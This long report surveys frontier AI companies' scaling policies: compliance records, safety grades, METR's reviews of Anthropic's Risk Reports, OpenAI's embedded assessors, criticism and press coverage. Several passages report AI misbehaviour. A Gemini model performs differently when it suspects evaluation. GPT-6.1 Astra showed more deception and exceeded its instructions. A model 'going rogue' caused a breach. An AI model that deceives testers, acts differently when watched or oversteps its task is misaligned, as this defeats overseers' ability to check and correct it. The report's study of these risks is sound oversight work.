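| Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver, G42, Cohere | First version, by March 2025 | No revision recorded by December 2025 | None known | None known |
| Mistral AI, Zhipu AI | None published by late 2025 | – | – | None known |
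| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI | None in METR's December 2025 comparison | – | – | None known |

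## Outside reviews and grades: what can be verified about compliance

Outsiders can check whether and when a company published what its policy requires, but rarely whether it ran the required tests or obtained the required approvals. METR has had the closest look so far, working with Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. It agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed little risk of catastrophe through automated research, but it thought Anthropic's public report understated how much research was accelerating. No published audit appears to compare a whole scaling policy with a company's internal records.

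### What public documents can settle

Public documents are enough to reveal missed deadlines and unexplained changes, but they are much weaker evidence of what happened inside a company. When a system card states that staff finished a test before release, for example, readers have to take the company's word for it.

| Question | Evidence needed | Outside checks so far |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company publish its report on time? | Public documents | Critics noticed the late model cards for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 |
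| Does the changelog cover every important change? | Both versions of the policy | Steven Adler found an omission in OpenAI's |
| Does the evidence support the company's conclusion about risk? | Unredacted reports and internal data | METR, for parts of two Anthropic Risk Reports |
| Did the right people approve a release beforehand? | Internal records | None known |
| Do the model weights have the promised protection? | Access to security systems and logs | No published audit known |

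### Grades based mostly on the public record

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies in July on 37 indicators in six areas. An expert panel awards the grades, which range from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). The institute also surveys the companies, and five of them took part for the first time in the previous edition, according to *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025).

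| Company | Score | Grade, July 2026 | Grade, December 2025 | Grade for safety frameworks, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | C- |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | 0.88 | D- | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F |
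| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded | F |

Only four of the 37 indicators concern safety frameworks. Most of the others assess conduct, such as how much a company discloses or what harm its products do now, but not whether that conduct follows the company's own policy. A company that kept every promise in a modest policy could therefore score lower than one that broke a promise in an ambitious policy. Between the two editions, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, but its overall grade stayed at C+. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) pointed out that the scores also do not certify how safely a model behaves in use.

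The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Readers can check this by comparing versions of the policies. The finding covers only commitments to pause, so it is compatible with Google DeepMind's framework having become stricter in most other respects.

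SaferAI, a French nonprofit, grades the text of the policies. In 2025 it scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent, and Anthropic's was the highest. These ratings show how complete a policy is on paper, but a company could score well and still ignore its policy.

Google DeepMind told the *Guardian* in July 2025 that reports by SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute did not account for all its safety work. That is a fair objection to any grade based mainly on public documents, but the company could fix much of the problem by publishing more.

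### METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that section of the report with access to some non-public material. It agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate.

Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and how the questions were framed. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one, and it thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion only because of later evidence, including METR's own tests of the model.

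METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response. The Risk Report was informative enough in this case for outside experts to find a specific error and challenge the reasoning. But METR published its review on May 8, three months after Opus 4.6 went on sale, so the review could not have affected the release.

METR had less independence in two later reviews. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, relying mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also had ten working days to test the model. Anthropic could edit METR's summary before publication, although METR approved the final text.

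The other review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covered that section of the August report and was based only on Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Readers can therefore trust that METR meant what it published, but they might never see an unfavourable review if the company can veto it.

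The terms for outside evaluators then improved. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". It also named SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess.

### The August Risk Report and the factor of 1.97

METR's most thorough work at Anthropic ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly for analysing data.

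Anthropic also gave METR the private version of the Risk Report, benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal figures on training, but could decline individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

The main dispute was over Anthropic's estimate of how much progress had accelerated. Its AI research threshold depends largely on whether the pace of progress has doubled, and the public report gave the acceleration as less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

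METR used the private figures to calculate a factor of 1.97 for one of the leading indicators. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The difference matters because "less than a factor of 2" covers a wide range of yearly gains. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain, as in Anthropic's own example, doubling the pace would bring an 81-fold gain. An acceleration of 1.2 would bring about a 14-fold gain (9 to the power of 1.2), while 1.97 would bring about a 76-fold gain. A reader of the public report couldn't tell whether Anthropic was near the bottom or the top of this range.

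METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, the date the report covered, but did not conclude that it had. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. The question could not be decided from the number alone, because the policy's definition of the threshold includes other conditions.

On this evidence, Anthropic did what its policy literally required. The company had to state whether it believed it had crossed the threshold, and its public figure was accurate because 1.97 is less than 2. But the public report did not convey how close the estimate was to 2 or how much doubt the company had.

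There is a good case that this section was "significantly redacted" by Anthropic's own definition, since readers of the public version could not judge how close the call was. But the policy did not require an outside review, because it requires one only if a model has also crossed the AI research threshold. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed it, so its answer to a disputed question determines whether an outsider must check that answer. Anthropic let METR check it anyway.

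The rest of the report told outsiders a lot. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, had been sceptical of such reports but found much that was new in its 186 pages, some of it alarming. His favourable view assumed that Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst. METR's review tested that assumption for one section and found an understatement, but nothing catastrophic that had been hidden.

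The review came out on November 5, almost four months after the date the report covered. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold.

### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addressed a broader question than the review did. METR estimated how quickly Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks, whose results people or programs can grade, compared with March 2024 to October 2025. It based the estimate partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

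| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Overall judgment of most METR staff on the project | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |
| Benchmark index, main analysis | 1.9 times, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Benchmark index, other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Benchmark index, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

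METR offered two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an earlier estimate of about 1.7 rose to about 1.9 once METR included the newer internal models. He adds that these unreleased models make it less plausible that Claude Mythos brought a single jump and progress was otherwise no faster, as a sceptic could argue from released models alone.

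METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October, but was very unsure. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for the training run, and the experiment may not produce anything useful.

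METR's estimate also doesn't directly show whether Anthropic's threshold has been met, because version 3.4 of the policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If METR's comparison period included a slow stretch, progress could be twice as fast as in that period but less than twice the fastest earlier rate.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, nevertheless thought the threshold had been crossed. She based this on the public report and the text of the policy (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). She was judging the situation in November, so her view doesn't contradict her colleagues' more cautious view of the July models.

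### What the redactions left out

METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

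Zinner says the missing material included forecasts of how future models would perform, and Mowshowitz says it included an analysis of what might slow the acceleration. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, Sam McCandlish, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Brinsa, McCandlish also accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

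This argument has some force, since publishing methods for faster progress could increase the danger the policy is meant to reduce. But Anthropic based its November finding on forecasts about future models that the public cannot see. At least one outside organisation, METR, examined some of these forecasts before Anthropic announced the finding, but it did not review the finding itself.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

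OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on September 12 that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to the company's systems. Two months later, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations: METR, the safety testing group Apollo Research, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the terms for those two groups. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of the others.

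| Assessor | What it will examine | Published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether training encourages models to subvert their controls, whether they do so in tests or internal use, and whether their reasoning would give them away | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings, to monitor and debug training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; some findings public |
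| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including cases its monitors missed; probably also a new test of the monitors | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; one public report, and a fuller assessment planned for 2027 |

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

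Transluce takes no payment and controls the text of its report, subject to redactions. It will disclose which access requests OpenAI declined. The board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the unredacted findings.

The most serious restriction is that Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce found that such a model regularly deceived OpenAI's tests, the committee would learn of it but the public would not. OpenAI did not plan to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach, the company's best-known failure, so this rule would keep findings about that kind of model from the public.

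Critics thought the programme fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She argued that interviews matter because employees can tell assessors what they have missed. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that it expected to deepen its relationships with assessors over time, and that assessors could ask to speak to staff not on the approved list.

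Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and the questions they would study, but agreed that OpenAI had not done what Altman promised. He thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work.

None of the four is known to have published results from the programme by early December, and Transluce's six weeks will not end until January. Their work may show whether OpenAI's models and monitors behave as the company claims. But none of the published assignments includes checking whether OpenAI followed its Preparedness Framework when it released Astra.

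### Which promises an auditor could check

Even with more access, auditors could not verify every promise. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warned that discussion of auditing was getting ahead of the science. Companies do not yet make standardised safety claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A model may score well only because training taught it to do well on the tests.

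Apollo Research ran into a similar problem when it tested Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The model misbehaved much less often than its predecessors, but it also more often mentioned that it might be under evaluation, which made Apollo less confident in the improvement. In one test, Argon wrote "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". Apollo's results are useful evidence about the model, but they cannot establish whether Google was right to judge the remaining risk acceptable.

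Procedural promises are much easier to check. An auditor with access to OpenAI's records could find out whether the Safety Advisory Group assessed a Safeguards Report on Astra before September 1, without deciding how safe Astra was. With similar access at other companies, an auditor could check when Anthropic finished each required test, or who at Google approved a safety case.

Anthropic's policy calls for a third party to review about once a year whether staff carried out each required step, while OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not. METR reviewed Anthropic's arguments about risk rather than its compliance with these steps, so its reviews were not a substitute. Anthropic's 2024 list of four of its own procedural lapses is probably still the most detailed public account of such lapses at any of the three main companies.

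## What specialists and campaigners say about whether the policies work

Specialists generally credit scaling policies with some better safeguards and more disclosure, but many doubt that the policies can restrain a company while its rivals keep going. Some, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now want legislation as well. The deeper disagreement is over whether a policy that can't restrain a company is still worth having, or whether it does harm by making dangerous work look responsible.

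### The claim that good practice spreads

The most ambitious case for Anthropic's approach is Amodei's "Race to the Top". He argues that a company that shows responsible practices are possible can lead its competitors to adopt them, making the total risk from AI lower than if the company did not exist. His main example is recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

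The mechanism is plausible, but in this example Amodei doesn't name the practice or the companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but says candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Rivals would then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits.

GovAI counts 11 companies that adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic published its scaling policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz credits the policy with the ASL-3 safeguards, with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks, and with giving California and New York an idea to put into law. He is often a harsh critic of Anthropic, so his account carries more weight than the company's own. It shows that the policies spread, but not that they reduced the danger. Bad practice can spread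 in the same way, and GovAI fears that other companies will use version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review backed by some thirty governments, calls these frameworks the most detailed form of voluntary risk management that AI companies use, but describes their effectiveness as uncertain. The frameworks rarely quantify how much risk is acceptable, unlike the rules for aviation or nuclear power. The report also cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly.

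### The claim that disclosure is the main benefit

GovAI concluded that version 3.0 was, on balance, justified because it is "better to be honest about constraints" than to keep promises that the company won't follow. It hoped other companies would copy the Risk Reports and Roadmaps. Mowshowitz also counted the Risk Reports and the Roadmap among the few commitments that matter, but he was less happy with the new text. In the second part of his review, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he found nothing likely to "importantly bind" the company. He concluded that the policy comes down to trust because Anthropic can change it at any time.

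METR's reviews support this position, since METR used the Risk Reports to find errors and an understatement. But disclosure only reduces risk if somebody can act on it. When Anthropic announced in November that it had met its AI research threshold, no regulator or outside body had to act.

An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity, defended the change in an Effective Altruism Forum post titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The employee accepted that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was making a binding promise, but argued that the company had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. The policy texts only partly support this, since version 1.0 ruled out ordinary competition as a reason for doing so.

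### Nathan Calvin and Dario Amodei

In October 2026, someone leaked a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, described the draft as the company's published proposals translated into legislative language. The draft would have overridden much of state law.

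Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, wrote on October 19 that Anthropic's answer was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue. Amodei replied at length on X two days later (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out Calvin's list of nine things that made him doubt what kind of company Anthropic was, and summarises Amodei's answers.

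| Calvin's criticisms | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| An in-house chip team; deals for $500 billion of computing power; Claude "leading" 26 percent of AI development tasks; heavy spending of computing power on speeding up AI research | Ordinary business that predates his call to slow down |
| Version 3 of the scaling policy, which dropped the promise to slow or stop alone; a weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on internal use | Both were necessary for flexibility |
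| A letter to Congress blaming hacking by Claude on a misconfiguration; the comment "you can't do safety from second place"; the draft bill | Anthropic could have handled these better, and he takes responsibility |

Amodei answered with nine decisions of his own from the past year that he said had cost Anthropic money or its lead:

- supporting California's SB 53 and other state laws
- strict biological safeguards
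- the delay to Mythos
- *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay on regulation
- a clash with the US Department of War
- support for export controls
- refusing to sell to companies controlled from China
- long risk reports and system cards
- a gift of 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund

His best example is Mythos, a class of model that Anthropic had in February, four months before it put one on general sale. Amodei thought that by waiting, the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

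Several of these decisions were expensive, as Mowshowitz accepts, though he also thinks that legitimate outside considerations compelled Anthropic to act in several cases. The list is weak evidence about the scaling policy, because only the biological safeguards and the reports correspond to things the policy requires. The policy did not require Anthropic to hold back Mythos. The nine examples suggest that Anthropic's leaders are willing to make sacrifices, but they do not show whether the policy would constrain leaders who were unwilling.

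Flexibility is a reason for dropping the promise to slow down, but it doesn't replace the assurance that the promise gave outsiders. It is an even weaker reason for leaving rules on internal use out of the compliance framework. SB 53 lets a company rewrite its framework if it gives reasons, so Anthropic could have included those rules and changed them later.

### What OpenAI's framework guarantees

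In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined what OpenAI's policy requires the company to do. They used affordance theory, which studies how an object's design makes some actions easier and others harder. For example, a locked door prevents entry, while people can ignore a "keep out" sign.

The researchers first compared the risks in version 2 of the Preparedness Framework with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that sorts more than 1,600 risks into 24 categories. They then classified how clauses of the framework affect three decision makers: OpenAI's leadership, the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee. A clause can request, demand, encourage, discourage, refuse or allow an action. Demands and refusals are the strongest because nobody can work around them.

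Coggins and colleagues reached three findings:

- The framework requests tests for a small minority of the 24 categories and demands none.
- It encourages the release of models with "Medium" capabilities, the level below High in OpenAI's 2023 text.
- It allows the chief executive to release more dangerous models, especially if rivals do.

The third finding is the most useful because it depends on specific clauses that OpenAI could have written differently, such as the one that lets the leadership reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice or act without it. The board can reverse a decision, but the researchers classify this as a request too, because nothing compels the board to step in.

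The other two findings are less convincing. The researchers stress that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", but by that standard no voluntary policy could require anything, however strict its wording. The claim about Medium models relies on OpenAI's decision to delete the Low and Medium labels, which looks more like permission than encouragement. The paper is also out of date in describing the chief executive, Sam Altman, as one of the leaders of the board's safety committee, which he left in September 2024. The researchers acknowledge that they studied one company's document and did not systematically examine how it interacts with the law.

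Astra is a partial test of the paper's conclusion. OpenAI ran the tests that its framework requests and paused some of the work because of the results, so the framework had some influence. But the paper's claim is about guarantees, and a company can follow a framework that nobody could have forced it to follow. A harder test would be a case where the Safety Advisory Group recommended against a release and the leadership wanted to go ahead. Nothing OpenAI has published about Astra describes such a conflict.

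The Hugging Face breach fits the paper's first finding better. Less than a year before the breach, Coggins and colleagues had pointed out that version 2 calls for research on models going "rogue", but not for systematic tests.

### Why many specialists want a law

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The Associated Press (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, called the decision a delay and attributed it to concerns raised by OpenAI's own researchers. The model had done badly on alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions while pursuing a task.

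*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. This objection applies even when a company behaves well, because the public has no say in the standard OpenAI sets, and OpenAI could lower it for the next model.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) makes the same objection in terms of political theory. It assesses several kinds of AI governance on six dimensions of legitimate authority, and rates the leading companies' voluntary commitments as failing on four and strained on the other two. Its main criticism is that the companies define safety, test themselves against their own definition and interpret the results. That accurately describes OpenAI's handling of Astra, although the outside assessors who started work this autumn now do a little of the testing.

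Competition is a second reason for a law. In October, Anthropic said GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's restraint had given defenders some months to repair their systems but could not stop another developer from developing the same ability.

Many people inside the companies share this concern. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement, employees asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". A copy of the signature list that akrolsmir (2026) made on July 28 has 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes a newsletter on AI, put the total at about 1,337. The signatories include chief scientists and company founders, who could slow their own companies'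 work to some extent. Their request for government help suggests they doubt that one company can do enough alone.

Amodei's November essay proposes legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and slower development at the frontier. He wants states to stay free to pass stricter laws in most areas and does not want compliance with an AI law to shield companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz strongly agrees on both points. He adds that liability alone is not enough, because the companies' incentives differ from the public's.

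A law would not by itself ensure that the policies work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that existing rules generally require companies to have some safety policy but contain few standards for what it must achieve. An auditor would then be checking a company against promises it chose itself. The paper also warns that granting broad protection from lawsuits in return for shallow audits by unqualified auditors would leave almost everyone worse off.

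### The charge of false assurance

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of academics, campaigners and technology executives published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuse it of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also accuse it of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges".

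People often associate the statement with the Future of Life Institute, whose founders Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre signed it, but its contact addresses belong to another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety. The center announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had joined the coalition. Frank's *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (2026) reports that about 430 people had signed by the evening of November 19.

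The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl and three Fields medallists. Leaders of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, also signed. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, noted that Guillaume Verdon, who promotes faster technological progress as "Beff Jezos", signed too. The signatories disagree so widely about AI that they probably could not have agreed on a remedy, though they could agree on a verdict about Anthropic's reputation. The published text calls on readers to reject the company's attempt to "amass power" and does not ask for any particular law or pause.

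The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) is more specific. In it, Aguirre asks Anthropic to stop pursuing self-improving AI immediately and to push for binding legislation that makes its competitors stop too. Tegmark calls Anthropic "the most guilty" of the AI companies because it warns the public about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a competitive advantage. The release also quotes a line about curbing Anthropic's political influence that is not in the published statement.

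Anthropic did weaken its pledges, but the charge that it did so "quietly" is only partly fair. It announced the end of its unconditional pause publicly, but its changelog left out the earlier exception for careless rivals. The institute also accuses Anthropic of removing "key tripwires" for self-improving AI, but Anthropic dropped only the lower of its two AI research thresholds. Eight days before the institute's release, it declared that the other had been met.

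Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and another signatory, writes as So8res (2026) in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that he is not sure whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because one can do it more safely than the competition. But he argues that anyone who takes on that responsibility must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. Even a strict scaling policy would fall short of this standard, since it governs only how a company competes.

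### Employees who left, and one who stayed

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (quoted in Newport, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agreed in reply that people there earnestly believe AI could kill everyone, and put the chance of that above 10 percent within a decade. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reported the resignation as the latest of several over safety.

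Amodei later said in an interview that Coxon's concerns were not primarily about Anthropic. According to Soares, Coxon rejected this almost immediately, and his post does name both companies. His quoted complaint is about the race itself, and he does not accuse Anthropic of breaking its scaling policy, so the complaint would remain even if Anthropic followed every clause. Steven Adler's complaint about the change that OpenAI left out of its changelog was narrower, and a better policy could address it.

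### Disagreements about facts and about standards

Few of these verdicts turn on whether companies follow their policies. Most concern the other three senses of "working".

| Who | Main sense | Question they ask |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Protective | Does Anthropic's example lower the risk from the whole industry? |
| GovAI | Informative | Does the policy honestly tell outsiders what the company will do? |
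| Calvin | Binding | Will Anthropic slow down if it cannot show that the risk is acceptable? |
| Coggins and colleagues | Binding | Can the chief executive ignore the policy? |
| Future of Life Institute | Protective | Does the policy stop the company from building AI that improves itself? |

GovAI and Calvin agree on what Anthropic did in version 3.0. GovAI prefers an honest weak promise to a strong one that the company would break, while Calvin objects to losing the strong promise. More evidence about the text would not resolve their disagreement. Similarly, Jackson and OpenAI agree that GPT-6.1 Astra should not have gone on sale in October but disagree about who should decide.

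Amodei and Tegmark disagree about whether Anthropic's presence at the frontier makes the industry safer or mainly makes it faster. Amodei concedes that leading the field speeds it up and, in a footnote, that a company can encourage good practice without being in front, though less powerfully. The footnote undercuts the earlier comment about safety from second place. In his response to the essay, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's example draws other companies into both races, towards superintelligence and towards better practice, and he considers Anthropic's best practice "still woefully inadequate". If he is right, the better practice does not make up for the added speed, even if every rival copies Anthropic's policy.

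Mowshowitz and Amodei also disagree about how much careful work can reduce the danger. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz agrees that, leaving aside the economic and social effects, safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he doubts that the same approach will be enough for superintelligence. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. Anthropic's scaling policy does not specify what evidence would lead the company to that conclusion.

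## How the press, politicians and the public treat the policies

In a small sample of news stories, reporters presented OpenAI's framework as a rule that slowed Astra, and they described Anthropic as having abandoned its promise to pause. When Anthropic held back training and releases in November 2026, the stories did not mention its policy. Legislators in California and New York used the policies as a model for law, but several senators now argue that voluntary safety measures are not enough. Polls find little trust in AI companies and broad support for mandatory rules, but none of the poll questions discussed here names a scaling policy.

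### A way to sort the coverage

A news story can present a scaling policy in three ways, and a few words usually decide which.

- Working constraint: the policy made the company do something or stop doing it. Typical wording is "as required by" or "the policy forced".
- Statement of intent: the policy describes what the company says it will do. Typical wording is "said it would", "aims to" or "voluntary framework".
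- Failed or abandoned: the company broke, dropped or weakened the policy. Typical wording is "rolled back", "eased" or "broke its promise".

Only the reporters' own words count, since a reporter may quote a critic without agreeing. A story that discusses two companies' policies gets an entry for each. Stories that cover an event without mentioning the policy form a separate group.

Three of the six articles in the sample appeared on November 30, 2026. Nolan (2026) covered Amodei's essay for *Fortune* in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Lotz covered it for Axios, and Eadicicco covered it for CNN. The Semafor entry is based on the article's headline, and the CNN entry is based on the headline and summary.

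| Event | Article | Company | Deciding words | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revision, April 2025 | Goldman and Kahn, *Fortune* | OpenAI | "said it would consider" | Statement of intent |
| Anthropic's version 3.0, February 2026 | Semafor | Anthropic | "eases AI safety restrictions" | Failed or abandoned |
| Anthropic's version 3.0, looking back from August | Axios | Anthropic | "rolled that back" | Failed or abandoned |
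| Astra delay, August 2026 | Axios | OpenAI | "as required by" | Working constraint |
| Anthropic's delay and pause, November 2026 | Nolan, *Fortune* | Anthropic | None | Policy not mentioned |
| Anthropic's delay and pause, November 2026 | Lotz, Axios | Anthropic | None | Policy not mentioned |
| Anthropic's delay and pause, November 2026 | Eadicicco, CNN | Anthropic | None | Policy not mentioned |

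Of the entries on OpenAI, one treats its policy as a working constraint and one as a statement of intent. Of those on Anthropic, two treat its policy as failed or abandoned and three don't mention it. The sample is small and hand-picked, so it cannot show how the press as a whole treats either company. It includes no story on Astra's release in September or on Anthropic's finding, on November 10, that it had met its AI research threshold.

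### How the wording compares with the events

The rule about quotations matters most for the *Fortune* story of April 2025, which would probably move to "failed or abandoned" if quotations counted. Goldman and Kahn described OpenAI's revision mostly neutrally, but they also quoted or paraphrased eight outsiders, most of them critical. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought it was a mistake to give deception a lower priority. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, was glad that companies were explaining their methods. But she worried that they were playing down certain risks just as their models got closer to posing them, and concluded that "voluntary commitments only go so far". A safety researcher who asked for anonymity defended OpenAI, arguing that persuasion is vague and hard to test before release.

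The story also overstated one change. OpenAI had dropped a fixed standard for safeguards, but Goldman and Kahn described the change as the end of a ban. They wrote that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above medium risk and would now consider releasing high-risk models with safeguards.

In its August story on Astra, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing down because its framework required it to, while Anthropic had withdrawn a similar commitment in February. Both descriptions are fair, but Axios may give the framework too much credit for the slowdown. It also reported that OpenAI staff told a security conference that week that the company was already slowing its research to improve security.

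Eleven days later, Constantin of the technology site The Next Web described the framework as the document OpenAI "has used to decide whether a model is too dangerous to ship", and in the next sentence reported OpenAI's view that it no longer fitted the company's systems. A policy can constrain a company and be out of date at the same time, so the three groups overlap more than the table suggests.

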